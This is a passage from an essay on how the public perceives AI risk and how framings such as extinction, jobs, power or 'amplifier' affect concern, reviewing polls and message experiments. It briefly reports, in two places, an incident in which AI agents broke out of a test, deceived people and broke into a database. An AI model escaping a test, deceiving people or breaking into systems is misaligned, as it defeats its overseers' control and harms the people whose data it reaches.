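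People also distrust those who make and use AI. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a majority worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. A May poll by CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, while 71 per cent thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Many respondents must therefore have believed both.

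People can call every concern important when they rate each one separately, but polls that make them choose show which concerns worry them more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about economic disruption or about AI falling out of human control.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about inequality also did poorly, which suggests that messages about concentrated power might too, although people can object to concentrated power without minding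 unequal incomes.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. The study measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards. It took place in October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident gave people a real example of AI agents breaking out of a test.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that most people see AI as one of many pressures that make life harder and less stable. They infer this partly from surveys in which richer people are more optimistic about AI and also trust institutions more. That pattern could have other explanations, such as richer people expecting to gain from AI. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, calling AI an amplifier of old problems would fit what people already think.

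### What the experiments varied

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read five about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

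In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the rise was similar, at 0.25. Both effects are modest, about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range.

The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the first experiment, reading about existential risk also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, it lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed significance. The third and largest experiment showed a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from no effect.

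The experiments therefore give no consistent evidence that talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. But parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited budgets, so stories about extinction could still divert time and money from addressing present harms. A survey of individual readers cannot show whether this happens.

Hoes and Gilardi also presented AI as the cause of harm in both sets of warnings. They varied the kind of harm people read about, but did not test warnings that presented competition or concentrated power as the cause instead.

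In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement. Of those given no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

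The balanced statement increased demand for intervention, but both it and the optimistic statement reduced stated willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Across the whole experiment, almost 43 per cent of people said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. Campaigners should therefore be wary of message tests that measure only what people say they will do.

Some researchers worry about wording that makes AI sound like a person. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI risk can mistake the autonomy of those who build and use AI for autonomy in the machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured participants' opinions before and after they read passages that described AI in more or less human terms, and found modest immediate effects. Replacing "AI decided"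 with "the company decided" may be more accurate, but is unlikely to persuade many people by itself.

*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the closest test of the amplifier idea. The FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions about AI and possible policies. One message in the first wave explained that AI can amplify bias in society, and one in the second wave blamed a society that puts corporate profits above the public interest. These messages resemble the descriptions of AI as an amplifier and as a question of power, but every message in the surveys was about bias. The analysis also compared each message only with no message, so it cannot show whether one description works better than another.

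None of these experiments tests the distinction between a risk of AI and a general problem that AI amplifies. To test it properly, researchers would give everyone the same account of a coordination failure or of value lock-in, and change only whether it blamed AI, an old social problem or the people in charge. They would then ask how urgent the problem seemed, who should act and whether anyone could still prevent it, and repeat the questions some weeks later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions, they would need about 1,600 people per version. Three versions and a control group would take 6,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

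### What each description gains and risks

Calling the problem an AI risk gives people something definite to regulate, such as a model, a training run or a data centre. Hoes and Gilardi's results also support the idea that warnings about AI can make a catastrophe seem more plausible. But Americans may not need much more persuading that AI should be regulated. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of both parties' supporters.

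The term "AI risk" could lose its meaning if people applied it to every harm that involves AI. Someone who hears it used for job losses, price fixing, dictatorship and extinction may no longer know what the speaker wants a regulator to do. This worry is reasonable but is conjecture, since the experiments did not test whether a longer list of dangers makes people take each one less seriously.

Describing these as general problems could bring in people who have no particular interest in AI. Trade unions already know how to bargain over new machinery, and competition lawyers know how to investigate a cartel. Whether the description would recruit them is conjecture. People's usual response to an old problem may also not be political. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

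Some evidence suggests that playing down what is new about AI can reassure people too much. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that participants in focus groups and interviews who feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when they read that AI is a computer process without human awareness. The institute considers this a success because people could then think about the choices humans make. But an AI system does not have to be conscious to deceive people or break into a database, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. The finding comes from conversations with small groups about a definition of AI, so it is only weak evidence of how people would react to the amplifier metaphor.

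One advantage of talking about power is that most Americans already suspect AI companies of wanting more of it. It also raises the question of who should be able to stop whoever controls the AI, which talk of "human control" leaves out. But "power" can mean several things. The research organisation Clearer Thinking lists authoritarian control, inequality and concentration of power as separate concerns about AI, and a law that reduced one of them might do little about the others.

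The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to move away from stories centred on corporate interests. It also finds that people tend to blame harm from AI on individual "bad actors" and then underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A speech about one greedy executive could encourage this view, while a speech about who appoints a company's auditors might not. This is an inference from the institute's research on bias, and nobody has tested it on speeches about lock-in.

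Structural language makes it harder to see who is responsible. It can also make the outcome sound inevitable, as when competition is said to drive everyone to build dangerous AI. Jedlička uses a bank run to explain how such a belief can help make itself true. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

Whether this could happen in an AI race depends on which game the companies are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, a gloomy forecast that lowered a hunter's trust in his partner from 70 to 60 per cent, below the two-thirds threshold, would cause the hunt to fail. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same forecast would change nothing, since both players defect anyway. So telling the leaders of AI companies that nobody will ever slow down could do harm if they are in a stag hunt. No experiment described here shows that structural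 language has this effect on them or on the public.

People can also feel helpless when they think of AI itself as the danger. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that people could relate to the killer robots in *Terminator*, and that he had no way to control AI because "It's going to evolve." A science teacher in Utah talked instead about the race with China and objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She was describing a coordination problem, but she spoke as if Americans could still choose not to race.
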